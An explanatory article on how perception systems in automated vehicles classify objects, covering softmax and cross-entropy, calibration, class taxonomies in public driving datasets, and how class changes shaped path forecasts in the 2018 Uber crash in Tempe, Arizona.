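# Loss functions and class taxonomies for perception systems facing ambiguous or out-of-taxonomy objects

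## How a perception system assigns a class

A perception system is the part of a robot or automated vehicle that turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. The description usually includes a class for each object, such as car, pedestrian or bicycle. The classes come from a label set, or taxonomy, a fixed list of names with rules for what belongs under each. After engineers settle the list, human annotators use it to label a large collection of examples. Training on these examples adjusts a neural network to reduce a loss function, a number that is high when the network's output disagrees with the annotator's label.

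The usual loss function assumes that each object belongs to exactly one class on the list. Most objects on a road do, but a person walking a bicycle fits two classes, and a mattress that has fallen off a truck may fit none. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. A car will probably drive the same way if its perception system classifies a bus as a truck, but it may not brake if a pedestrian is classified as a drifting plastic bag.

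### One object through a driving system

When a person walks a bicycle across the road ahead of an automated car, the car's cameras record images. Its lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, records a cloud of points, and its radar takes readings with radio waves. A detector searches these data and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, size, class and score between 0 and 1. A tracker links each detection to earlier detections of the same object, which gives the object an identity and an estimated velocity. A prediction module forecasts where the object will go over the next several seconds. The planner picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of the object's predicted path, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

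In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call this chain the classical design and say it is easier to debug because engineers can improve or replace one module at a time. Autoware and Apollo, two widely used software platforms, handle detection, tracking and prediction in separate submodules, according to the survey *To New Beginnings* (2025).

The detector's choice of class also affects tracking. Autoware's documentation page *multi_object_tracker* describes matching checks on size and distance that vary with the class label, and separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects. The pedestrian and bicycle models run at the same time. An older copy of the page, TIER IV's *multi object tracker*, explains that this lets an object switch between pedestrian and bicycle tracking.

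An object's label can also determine whether the system forecasts its path at all. Autoware's optional learned predictor, SIMPL, publishes only objects whose labels are on a configured list, so a bicycle gets no predicted path if the list contains only vehicles and pedestrians. The Uber test system involved in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, also tied forecasts to classes. It generally assumed that objects it had classified as vehicles would move with the traffic if they were in a travel lane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

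Many developers are now moving from separate modules to end-to-end systems, which learn to turn sensor data into driving commands as a single optimisation problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the shift to 2024 and 2025, when end-to-end systems began to outperform modular ones. One motive is that a perception module can do well on detection metrics that are only weakly related to good planning, a problem that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. The same survey argues that end-to-end systems still have internal structure, which developers train around the final driving behaviour. If such a system has an output that classifies objects, the mathematics of classification applies to it as it does to a stand-alone detector.

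### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Label sets in driving can be short. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve labels: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, over-drivable and under-drivable. The last two describe what the car may safely do. *ObjectClassification*, the Robot Operating System (ROS) message definition for these labels, gives a leaf as an example of something to drive over and an overpass as something to drive under. The message pairs a label with a probability from 0 to 1.

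To produce such a probability, a typical network first computes one raw score per class. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one over the listed classes.

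Cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classification, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class:

loss = −ln(p of the labelled class)

In this example, the label set has three classes and the network computes logits of 2, 1 and −1 for an object. The table gives the rounded softmax probabilities and the rounded loss for each possible label.

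| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this is the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 7.39 | 0.705 | 0.35 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2.72 | 0.259 | 1.35 |
| Car | −1 | 0.37 | 0.035 | 3.35 |

The loss is 0.35 if the annotator wrote "pedestrian" and nearly ten times as large if the annotator wrote "car". Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the examples, which in practice means raising the logit of the labelled class relative to the rest.

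Cross-entropy in this form does not account for how bad a particular confusion would be, which matters for ambiguous or out-of-taxonomy objects. If the label is "pedestrian" and the system gives it a probability of 0.705, the loss is 0.35 whether the remaining 0.295 is assigned to bicycle, to car or to both.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from each score in the table gives −3, −4 and −6 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An object that matches all three classes poorly can therefore get the same 0.705 for pedestrian as an object that matches the pedestrian class well.

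The more general form of cross-entropy sums −qₖ ln(pₖ) over the classes, where qₖ is the target for class k. An ordinary label sets one target to 1 and the others to 0. A soft label spreads the target over several classes, for instance 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for bicycle.

### Separate outputs and the background class

Softmax makes the classes compete for a fixed total. A network can instead pass each logit through its own sigmoid function,

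σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

which gives every class a separate yes-or-no probability. The logits 2, 1 and −1 then become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. They add up to 1.88, and nothing is wrong with that, because the outputs no longer describe mutually exclusive options. The loss becomes a sum over classes: −ln(p) for each class that the annotator marked and −ln(1 − p) for each class that the annotator did not. Annotators can mark two classes for one object, or none.

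At the lowered logits of −3, −4 and −6, the sigmoid outputs are about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.002, whereas softmax still gives pedestrian 0.705. Sigmoid can therefore give every class a low score when an object belongs to none of them. The formula does not guarantee that a network will compute low logits for a mattress, and only testing can establish that.

Detectors need a way to represent "none of these" because they score many candidate positions in every frame, and most contain only road, wall or sky. A softmax detector usually has an extra class for these positions, called background. Adding a background class with a logit of 0 to the three classes in the table changes the probabilities to 0.64 for pedestrian, 0.24 for bicycle, 0.03 for car and 0.09 for background. A sigmoid detector doesn't need the extra class, because the training target for a background position can be zero for every listed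 class.

A catch-all class such as "other" or "misc" is for objects that fit none of the specific classes, whereas background is for places with nothing to report. Training can blur this distinction. If annotators skip a mattress because no listed class fits it, the usual training procedure treats its location as background, and the loss then falls when the network detects nothing there.

### Thresholds and calibration

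To turn a detector's scores into decisions, engineers set a threshold, and the system discards every candidate that scores below it. A false positive is a reported object that does not exist, such as exhaust steam reported as a car, and it can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. A false negative is a real object that the system misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The right setting depends on how serious each error is, which a later decision step can take from a cost matrix. Engineers also count both errors separately for each class, so a bicycle reported as a pedestrian is a false negative for bicycle and a false positive for pedestrian, even though the system detected an object in the right place.

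Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives score thresholds for version 2.0.0 of the platform. The base version of its default lidar detector, CenterPoint, has a threshold of 0.35. A camera-only detector, BEVDet, keeps objects with a score of 0.2 or more, so it would keep a candidate with a score of 0.3 that CenterPoint would discard. The design had called for a high threshold on camera-only detections to limit the effect of false positives, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

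Whether that difference makes sense depends on what a score of 0.3 means in each network. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of the detections with a score near 0.8 are correct. If only 60% are, the detector is overconfident. Calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that ignored its input and always returned the overall frequency of each class would be perfectly calibrated on data with those frequencies, but useless for telling objects apart.

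Engineers can often improve calibration after training. One simple method divides all the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to fit examples held out from training. A temperature of 2 moves the probabilities in the table closer together, to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, without changing their order. Autoware instead handles differences in detector reliability with a settings file, where engineers specify whether the tracker should rely on each detector's probability that an object exists.

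Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that calibration concerns only the likelihood of being correct on data from the training distribution. A detector can therefore be well calibrated on the objects in its label set and still give an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, a score of 0.9 for "car".

### Clear, ambiguous and out-of-taxonomy objects

A saloon car thirty metres ahead in daylight is a clear case. The label set has a class for it, annotators agree on the label, and the sensor data are good enough to identify it. If the network misclassifies it, that is an ordinary error that more or better training may fix.

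The person walking a bicycle is an ambiguous object, meaning one that fits two or more listed classes, or whose listed class the sensor data cannot determine. The walking human figure fits "pedestrian", while the wheels and frame fit "bicycle". An annotator might also draw separate boxes for the person and the bicycle. A written rule can resolve this, for example by counting anyone who pushes a bicycle as a pedestrian, and then a correct label exists even though the object still looks like both. No rule helps when the ambiguity comes from the sensors. A few lidar points far down the road may belong to a cyclist seen head-on or to someone on foot, and the car has to get closer or use another sensor to find out.

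Getting closer does not help the system assign the mattress a correct specific class, because the label set has none. The mattress is therefore an out-of-taxonomy object, or unknown object. This status depends on the label set as well as the object, so engineers could change it by adding a mattress class, but they could not add a class for every kind of object that falls off trucks.

Autoware says its perception software should recognise traffic cones and road debris, such as cardboard, oil drums and wood, but its twelve labels include neither. These objects have to go under "unknown" or "hazard", which act as catch-all classes. The catch-all classes give the network a permitted output for a mattress, but they give the planner little information, because objects that behave quite differently share a label. According to Autoware, the tracker in version 2.0.0 applies its static-object model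 to everything in the hazard class, which suits a mattress better than a rolling drum.

### New classes and unusual inputs

Researchers use two terms for detecting inputs that fall outside what a network learned. Yang and colleagues define open-set recognition as requiring a classifier both to classify objects of known classes accurately and to detect objects of unknown classes. The system can then reject an unknown object by assigning it no specific class and passing the case to a fallback, such as slowing down or alerting a human driver. Out-of-distribution detection, in the broad sense, flags any input that differs from the training data, whether or not its class is new.

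The difference matters when a system sees a car in thick fog. If the training images all came from clear days, the foggy image is unusual, and an out-of-distribution detector in the broad sense should flag it. But the object is still a car, so an open-set recogniser would be wrong to reject it as an unknown class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives a similar example of a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a new concept for this system, while a car at night belongs to a familiar class but appears in conditions where performance may drop.

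They call the first change semantic shift and define it as a change in the distribution of attributes that fix an image's class, such as the object's shape. The second, covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of attributes that can vary without changing the class, such as the lighting. Both can happen together, as with a mattress at night.

Papers use the term "out-of-distribution detection" loosely. Yang and colleagues report that most papers on it look only for new classes, so in practice they address the same problem as open-set recognition but test it differently. Open-set tests usually hold back some classes from a single dataset, while out-of-distribution tests add images from other datasets. Those images can differ in style as well as class, and Wang and colleagues criticise standard large-scale tests for failing to separate the two. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*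 (2025), a review, reserves "out-of-distribution detection" for semantic shift and uses "anomaly detection" for covariate shift.

The choice of term matters less than how the network should respond. It should usually still recognise a car in fog, but it should not assign an object from a new class to any of the known classes. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the system to reject any input that departs from the training conditions, even if its class is familiar.

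The person walking a bicycle may need neither response. Both the person and the bicycle belong to known classes, and the training data may contain many similar scenes in ordinary light. A detector of new classes or unusual inputs could work as intended and not flag them. A low top probability does not identify the problem either, because the network can produce one for an object between two classes, a known object in bad weather or an object of no known class.

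## Label sets in driving, and the Tempe crash

The rules that accompany a label set determine whether a person walking a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects. These rules differ between the public datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors. A wheelchair user, for example, is a "rider" in one dataset and has no specific class in another.

### Four datasets

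Researchers recorded the KITTI dataset in 2011 by driving a station wagon with cameras and a lidar around Karlsruhe, Germany. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, defines eight classes: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and misc. Misc is a catch-all for objects such as trailers and Segways. Annotators drew boxes only around dynamic objects, which would normally exclude debris on the road.

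Cityscapes consists of street images from 50 cities. Its annotators labeled regions of pixels by class instead of drawing boxes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) defines every class. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists 30 classes, and the benchmark scores 19 of them.

The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Annotators labelled two frames per second with three-dimensional boxes in 23 classes (Fong, Liong and colleagues, *nuScenes Revisited*, 2025). The dataset's public detection challenge uses only ten classes.

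The Waymo Open Dataset, published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, is much larger, with 12.6 million three-dimensional boxes, but it has only four box classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Part of the data also has finer labels. Waymo provides pixel labels for 100,000 camera images in 28 categories, including trailer, ground animal and bird. Its labels for individual lidar points separate bicyclists from bicycles and include several catch-all classes, among them "other ground", "other vehicle" and "undefined".

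The table compares where five kinds of object go. For Waymo it covers the box labels only.

| Object | KITTI | Cityscapes | nuScenes | Waymo boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person walking a bicycle | Class list has pedestrian and cyclist, but no rule | Person; the bicycle has its own class | Class list has adult and bicycle, but no rule | Class list has pedestrian and cyclist, but no rule |
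| Wheelchair user | No specific class | Rider | Wheelchair; void in the challenge | No specific class |
| Trailer | Misc | Trailer, outside the scoring; truck if attached to one | Trailer | No specific class |
| Animal | No specific class | Dynamic, a void class | Animal; void in the challenge | No specific class |
| Debris | No specific class | Dynamic or static, both void | Debris; void in the challenge | No specific class |

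### Where the rules put people

In Cityscapes, the "person" class covers humans who would rely mainly on their legs to move, and it explicitly includes people pushing a bicycle. Someone standing next to a bicycle is also labelled a person if both legs are on the same side of it. Annotators can apply the rule by asking whether the human would walk if they moved one metre. If the image is dark or the human is far away, annotators may not be able to see the legs well enough to tell.

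Cityscapes labels the bicycle separately from the person, but it does not allow holes in a labelled object, so anything visible through an object takes that object's class. If the bicycle is between the camera and the person, the parts of her legs that show through the frame are labelled as bicycle.

Box labels can also be ambiguous where objects overlap. Fong and colleagues describe an extension of nuScenes that labels individual lidar points. Where two boxes overlap, as they may for a person holding a bicycle, the extension marks the shared points as noise and assigns them to neither object. These points make up less than 0.8% of the total for any class, so they have little effect on average scores, but they occur where two objects touch.

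Another option is to use a labelling standard from ASAM, an industry standards organisation, that lets annotators record relations between objects. The standard's example is a pedestrian and a bicycle. A dataset could then keep both classes and record that the two objects belong together. Annotators could instead use a soft label that covers both classes.

Cityscapes labels wheelchair users as "rider", a class for people who rely on a device to move, which also includes motorcyclists, skateboarders and people on horses. The rule is consistent, but the label would be a poor basis for predicting speed. The network must also separate human figures by what they are standing or sitting on. One baseline network of Cordts and colleagues scored 77.1% for person and 51.4% for rider on intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by their combined area. The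 gap can't be attributed to the definition alone, since a class can also score badly because it has few examples.

nuScenes gives wheelchair users their own class but contains very few examples of them. The nuScenes data card lists 503 boxes for wheelchair users and 208,240 for adult pedestrians. The dataset has two labelled frames per second, so one wheelchair user in view for ten seconds produces about twenty boxes, and the 503 may represent only a few dozen people.

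The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the team reduced the 23 classes to ten by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Wheelchair users, people in strollers and users of personal mobility devices became void. Low numbers alone do not explain this, because the team merged police officers, who had only 727 boxes, into "pedestrian" along with children and construction workers.

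Newer datasets can move objects out of the catch-all class. KITTI put Segways under misc, whereas *Mixed Signals* (2025) has one class for portable personal mobility vehicles, including Segways, hoverboards and electric scooters, and another for trailers. Its "pedestrian" class covers people travelling on foot, a definition that should include a person pushing a bicycle.

### What "void" and "DontCare" do

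Labels such as "void" and "DontCare" mark parts of the data to leave out, so a network usually doesn't learn to output them as catch-all classes. The datasets apply these labels differently.

KITTI uses "DontCare" for areas where annotators left objects unlabelled, for instance because they were too far from the lidar. Under KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, a detection in one of these areas does not count as a false positive. Developers can also use the areas during training to stop the detector from learning unlabelled distant cars as background. A Misc object, by contrast, has a box and a class, so a developer can train the network to output that class, ignore the box or treat it as background. The benchmark requires a predicted box to overlap the labelled box by 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists.

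In Cityscapes, void pixels have no effect on training or scoring. Cordts and colleagues ignored them when training their own networks, so the pixels produced no gradient, the signal that changes a network's weights. If a training image contains a dog, the loss is the same whether the network labels it road, person or vegetation. The network therefore doesn't learn to label dogs as background or as anything else, but on the road it still has to assign a dog's pixels to one of the 19 scored classes.

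The void classes in nuScenes can have a harsher effect. Once a developer removes the wheelchair boxes, ordinary training treats wheelchair users as background, like a mattress that annotators skipped. Scoring can also penalize a network that detects them. If it detects a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, the detection has no labelled box to match, so it would count as a false positive unless the scoring rules make an exception.

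The nuScenes annotators did not box individual bicycles in bicycle racks, so the metrics ignore racks. The team also deleted the lidar points inside racks when it trained its lidar baseline, PointPillars, which kept the detector from learning that a bicycle in a rack is background.

### Why a catch-all class is a poor class

A network learns a class from features that its examples share. Cars vary, but most have wheels, windows and a similar size. The Cityscapes class "dynamic" includes animals, luggage, movable bins, chairs and tables, which have no common shape and are grouped only because no other class fits them. A network trained on this class can learn what its particular chairs and animals look like, but that does little to help it classify a mattress as "dynamic".

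A catch-all class could still work as a "none of these" output if the network gave unfamiliar objects low logits for every specific class. If the logits for pedestrian, bicycle and car are −3, −4 and −6, and the catch-all class always has a logit of 0, softmax gives the catch-all class a probability of 0.93. If the three logits are instead 2, 1 and −1, it gets only 0.09, as the background class did. But if a mattress produces a logit of 2 for "car", then "car" gets a higher probability than the catch-all class, and training on chairs and dogs does not prevent that.

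Even a specific class is hard to learn when its members look very different. In the nuScenes experiments, the PointPillars detector had an average precision of 68.4% for cars but only 4.1% for construction vehicles. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The *nuScenes* paper attributes part of the difficulty to the wide variation in construction vehicles' size and shape, and Fong and colleagues also found that they have the most irregular sizes in the dataset. Construction vehicles are also among the dataset's rarest classes, so variety is only part of the explanation. A catch-all class usually has both problems, because it contains many kinds of object and few examples of each.

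Members of a catch-all class also have no typical behaviour. In nuScenes, moving cars average 6.6 metres per second, bicycles 4 and pedestrians 1.3. A tracker can use averages like these to guess a newly detected object's speed until it has a measurement, but an average over dogs, chairs and cardboard boxes would not describe any of them.

Some catch-all classes mix objects outside the taxonomy with poor views of objects in it. The Cityscapes class "static" includes fixed objects that have no class of their own, such as mountains and street lights, and areas that annotators could not identify because of distance or occlusion. A street light and a hidden car can therefore have the same label, although a closer look would allow a more specific label only for the car.

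Removing the catch-all class can be worse, because the system may then treat an unlabelled object as background. A catch-all detection at least gives the planner a position to avoid. Datasets that label occupied space have a similar class, "general object", for this purpose. The outcome then depends on how the prediction module and planner treat an object with that label.

### The crash in Tempe

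The system Uber was testing in 2018 had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, documentation for a software library that handles driving datasets, also lists nearly the same four types for Waymo's motion data: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US safety board that investigated the crash, reconstructed what the system recorded.

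| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Path forecast or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path forecast; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the left lane |
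| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the SUV's path, with a plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new class | The operator takes the steering wheel |

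Before the final second, the SUV was slowing for a right turn planned at the next intersection, not in response to the woman.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

### How the class determined the forecast

The system predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's class and location, so the system usually expected a vehicle in a travel lane to follow the traffic.

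The system assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object was heading. It treated these objects as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path. This would have been reasonable for a mattress, but a person on foot in the next lane could be in the SUV's path a few seconds later.

Each change of class also made the system disregard the object's tracking history when it generated a new path. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar had classified the woman as a vehicle and estimated her speed. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar classified her as "other", and the system treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. Over the next two and a half seconds, the system repeatedly went back to predicting that she would stay still when the class changed. When the class stayed the same for long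 enough, the system applied the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. She was walking across that lane towards the SUV's lane.

The static forecast 1.5 seconds before impact was especially unfortunate. The woman was partly in the SUV's lane, so the system planned to steer to the right of her, which would have avoided a stationary object. But she had come from the median on the left and was walking right, into the SUV's planned path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

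These errors came from how the classifier and the prediction module interacted. A sequence of positions can show that something is crossing a road without showing whether it is a pedestrian or a bicycle. The Uber system had those positions but used them only while the object's class stayed the same. In the nuScenes annotations, each object keeps one class for its whole track, and Fong and colleagues describe checking this by hand, but a detector on the road has no annotator to make its classes consistent.

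The role of the missing crosswalk is less clear, because the NTSB gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In its discussion of the crash data, it says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing without a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. Its description of the software implies that the system could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians but gave them no explicit goal. The software might still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross, as long as it continually classified them as pedestrians.

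According to the description of the software, the crosswalk affected the forecast, which was made after classification. The description does not explain why a crosswalk would affect the class itself. In either account, a correct "pedestrian" label in one frame would probably not have been enough, because the system needed the same label for long enough to build up a history.

### One second without braking

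At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking rate faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The system then began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

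Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could cause the car to make an extreme manoeuvre for no reason. The delay reduced that risk, but it also meant the car would brake later in real emergencies, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

After the second had passed, the system checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed; otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, it determined that it could not avoid the collision, so it sounded the alert, 0.2 seconds before impact.

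A rough calculation suggests that the earlier forecasts mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking. The SUV was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so 2.6 seconds before impact it was about 50 metres away. Within the system's braking limits, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left. Because the limits allowed braking to build up only gradually, braking immediately would have reduced its speed by about 8 mph over those 1.2 seconds.

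Harder braking could have slowed the SUV more. Police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, but Uber's system limited deceleration to about 0.71 g. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between their commands.

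Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the SUV gave her time to get past. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. Volvo was evaluating its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

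### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the classifier, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

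The NTSB listed three contributing failures by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a system usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

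The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its driving system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path. Uber expected a developmental system to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. The crash is therefore strong evidence that a catch-all class can mislead a planner, but it does not show that a better label set alone would have made the tests safe.

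### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber changed how the system combines sensor data and predicts paths, so that an object keeps its tracking history when its class changes. This addresses the repeated resets without requiring a new class or a more accurate classifier. The system can still measure the direction and speed of an object that alternates between "vehicle" and "other".

Uber also changed its system to brake up to the maximum allowed level in an emergency, even when braking can only reduce the severity of a collision. Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking became available while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB judged that this added layer of protection reduced the risk of testing, but still recommended that Uber complete a full safety management system for its tests.

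## What cross-entropy learns about objects between classes

A network trained with cross-entropy outputs a probability for each class, so it can split the probability between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for a person walking a bicycle. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the shares of such images that annotators put in each class. The same loss can produce a network that assigns nearly all the probability to one class when data is limited.

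### Why the best output equals the class frequencies

Suppose annotators label a large number of nearly identical images of a person walking a bicycle, and no written rule settles the class. They write "pedestrian" for 70% of the images and "cyclist" for 30%. If the network cannot tell the images apart, it gives them all the same output, p for pedestrian and 1 − p for cyclist. The average loss is then

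L(p) = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

| Pedestrian output | Cyclist output | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |

The last three rows are equally accurate, since each ranks pedestrian first and so agrees with the annotator 70% of the time. Their cross-entropy differs, and it is lowest when the predicted probability of pedestrian is 0.7.

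In a softmax network, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the class's probability minus its target. Consider an ambiguous object labeled "pedestrian" 70% of the time and "cyclist" 30% of the time. When the network's pedestrian output is 0.7, each "pedestrian" label raises the pedestrian logit by an amount proportional to 0.3, and each "cyclist" label lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The increases and decreases cancel on average (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7), so the output stays at 0.7.

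The result holds for any number of classes. If ηₖ is the true frequency of class k given the input, the expected loss splits into two sums over the classes:

−Σ ηₖ ln(pₖ) = −Σ ηₖ ln(ηₖ) + Σ ηₖ ln(ηₖ / pₖ)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the output is from the true frequencies. It is never negative. Because ln(t) is at most t − 1,

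Σ ηₖ ln(pₖ / ηₖ) ≤ Σ ηₖ (pₖ / ηₖ − 1) = Σ pₖ − Σ ηₖ ≤ 0

and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed. It equals zero only when pₖ = ηₖ for every class, so that output is the unique minimum. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives the same decomposition and proves that squared error has the same minimum. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

In the example, the entropy is 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611, and training cannot reduce it. If every annotator follows a rule like the one in Cityscapes, the frequencies become 1 and 0 and the lowest possible loss falls to zero. If annotators make the same mistake 30% of the time, the best output reproduces it, because the frequencies describe the labels rather than the objects.

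### Overconfidence from one label per image

The proof averages over every image and label that could occur. A real training set is finite and usually has one label per image. Its images differ in small details, so a large network can distinguish them and memorise each label. If the network gives each annotated label a probability of 0.99, its average training loss is 0.01, far below the 0.611 it would get from outputs of 0.7 and 0.3.

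Suppose the network sees a new image and gives 0.99 to the label of the most similar training image. That label will match a new annotator's label only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The network is then 99% confident but 58% accurate, and its average loss is 1.94. Real networks rarely copy labels this crudely, but the example shows how a lower training loss can come with worse probabilities on new images.

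*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to explain a change in the calibration of image classifiers. Earlier classifiers fit small datasets exactly and were poorly calibrated. Many newer ones train on so much data that reducing the training loss is nearly the same as reducing the loss on new images, and they are often well calibrated. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) likewise reports that cross-entropy falls far short of its theoretical guarantee when data is limited.

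A model can also fail because it is too simple. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, each object has a single measurement x. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3, so the true probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at x = 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which can't match these steps, so even the best curve is badly calibrated with unlimited data.

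For two-class problems, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss much on new data. Dividing the logits by a temperature is one such adjustment. They give only a heuristic argument for why large networks often satisfy this condition.

A driving dataset can be very large and still contain few people pushing bicycles, so the argument about large datasets may not apply to them. Poor calibration on these cases would barely change a calibration score averaged over all objects, because most objects are ordinary cars and pedestrians.

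### Unclear class or both classes

Both kinds of ambiguity can produce an output of 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist. A distant figure gets these scores if 70% of similar lidar readings in the training data came from people on foot. The scores can be the same for a woman pushing a bicycle ten metres ahead in daylight, if annotators can see what she is doing but disagree about which label applies.

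Softmax suits the distant figure because only one class is correct, so the probabilities should sum to one. The planner should allow for both walking and cycling speeds until the car gets closer. The same forecast would be misleading for the woman nearby, because there is no 30% chance that she is riding, and getting closer would not change the output. Evidential losses, covered in a later section, are designed to distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence.

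Sigmoid outputs work well for the nearby woman if annotators can mark both classes, because the best outputs are then both close to 1. Replacing softmax with sigmoid achieves little if each annotator must still choose one class, because the proof above then applies to each yes-or-no output separately, and the best values are again 0.7 and 0.3.

Sigmoid fits the distant figure less well because its separate outputs do not represent the fact that the two classes exclude each other. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) ran into a related difficulty in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* when they converted separate class scores into one distribution. They estimated the probability of background (no object) by multiplying the probabilities that each class is absent, then rescaled everything to sum to one. If the scores are 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist, the background term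 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rescaling gives 0.58 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.17 for background, even though every annotator saw someone.

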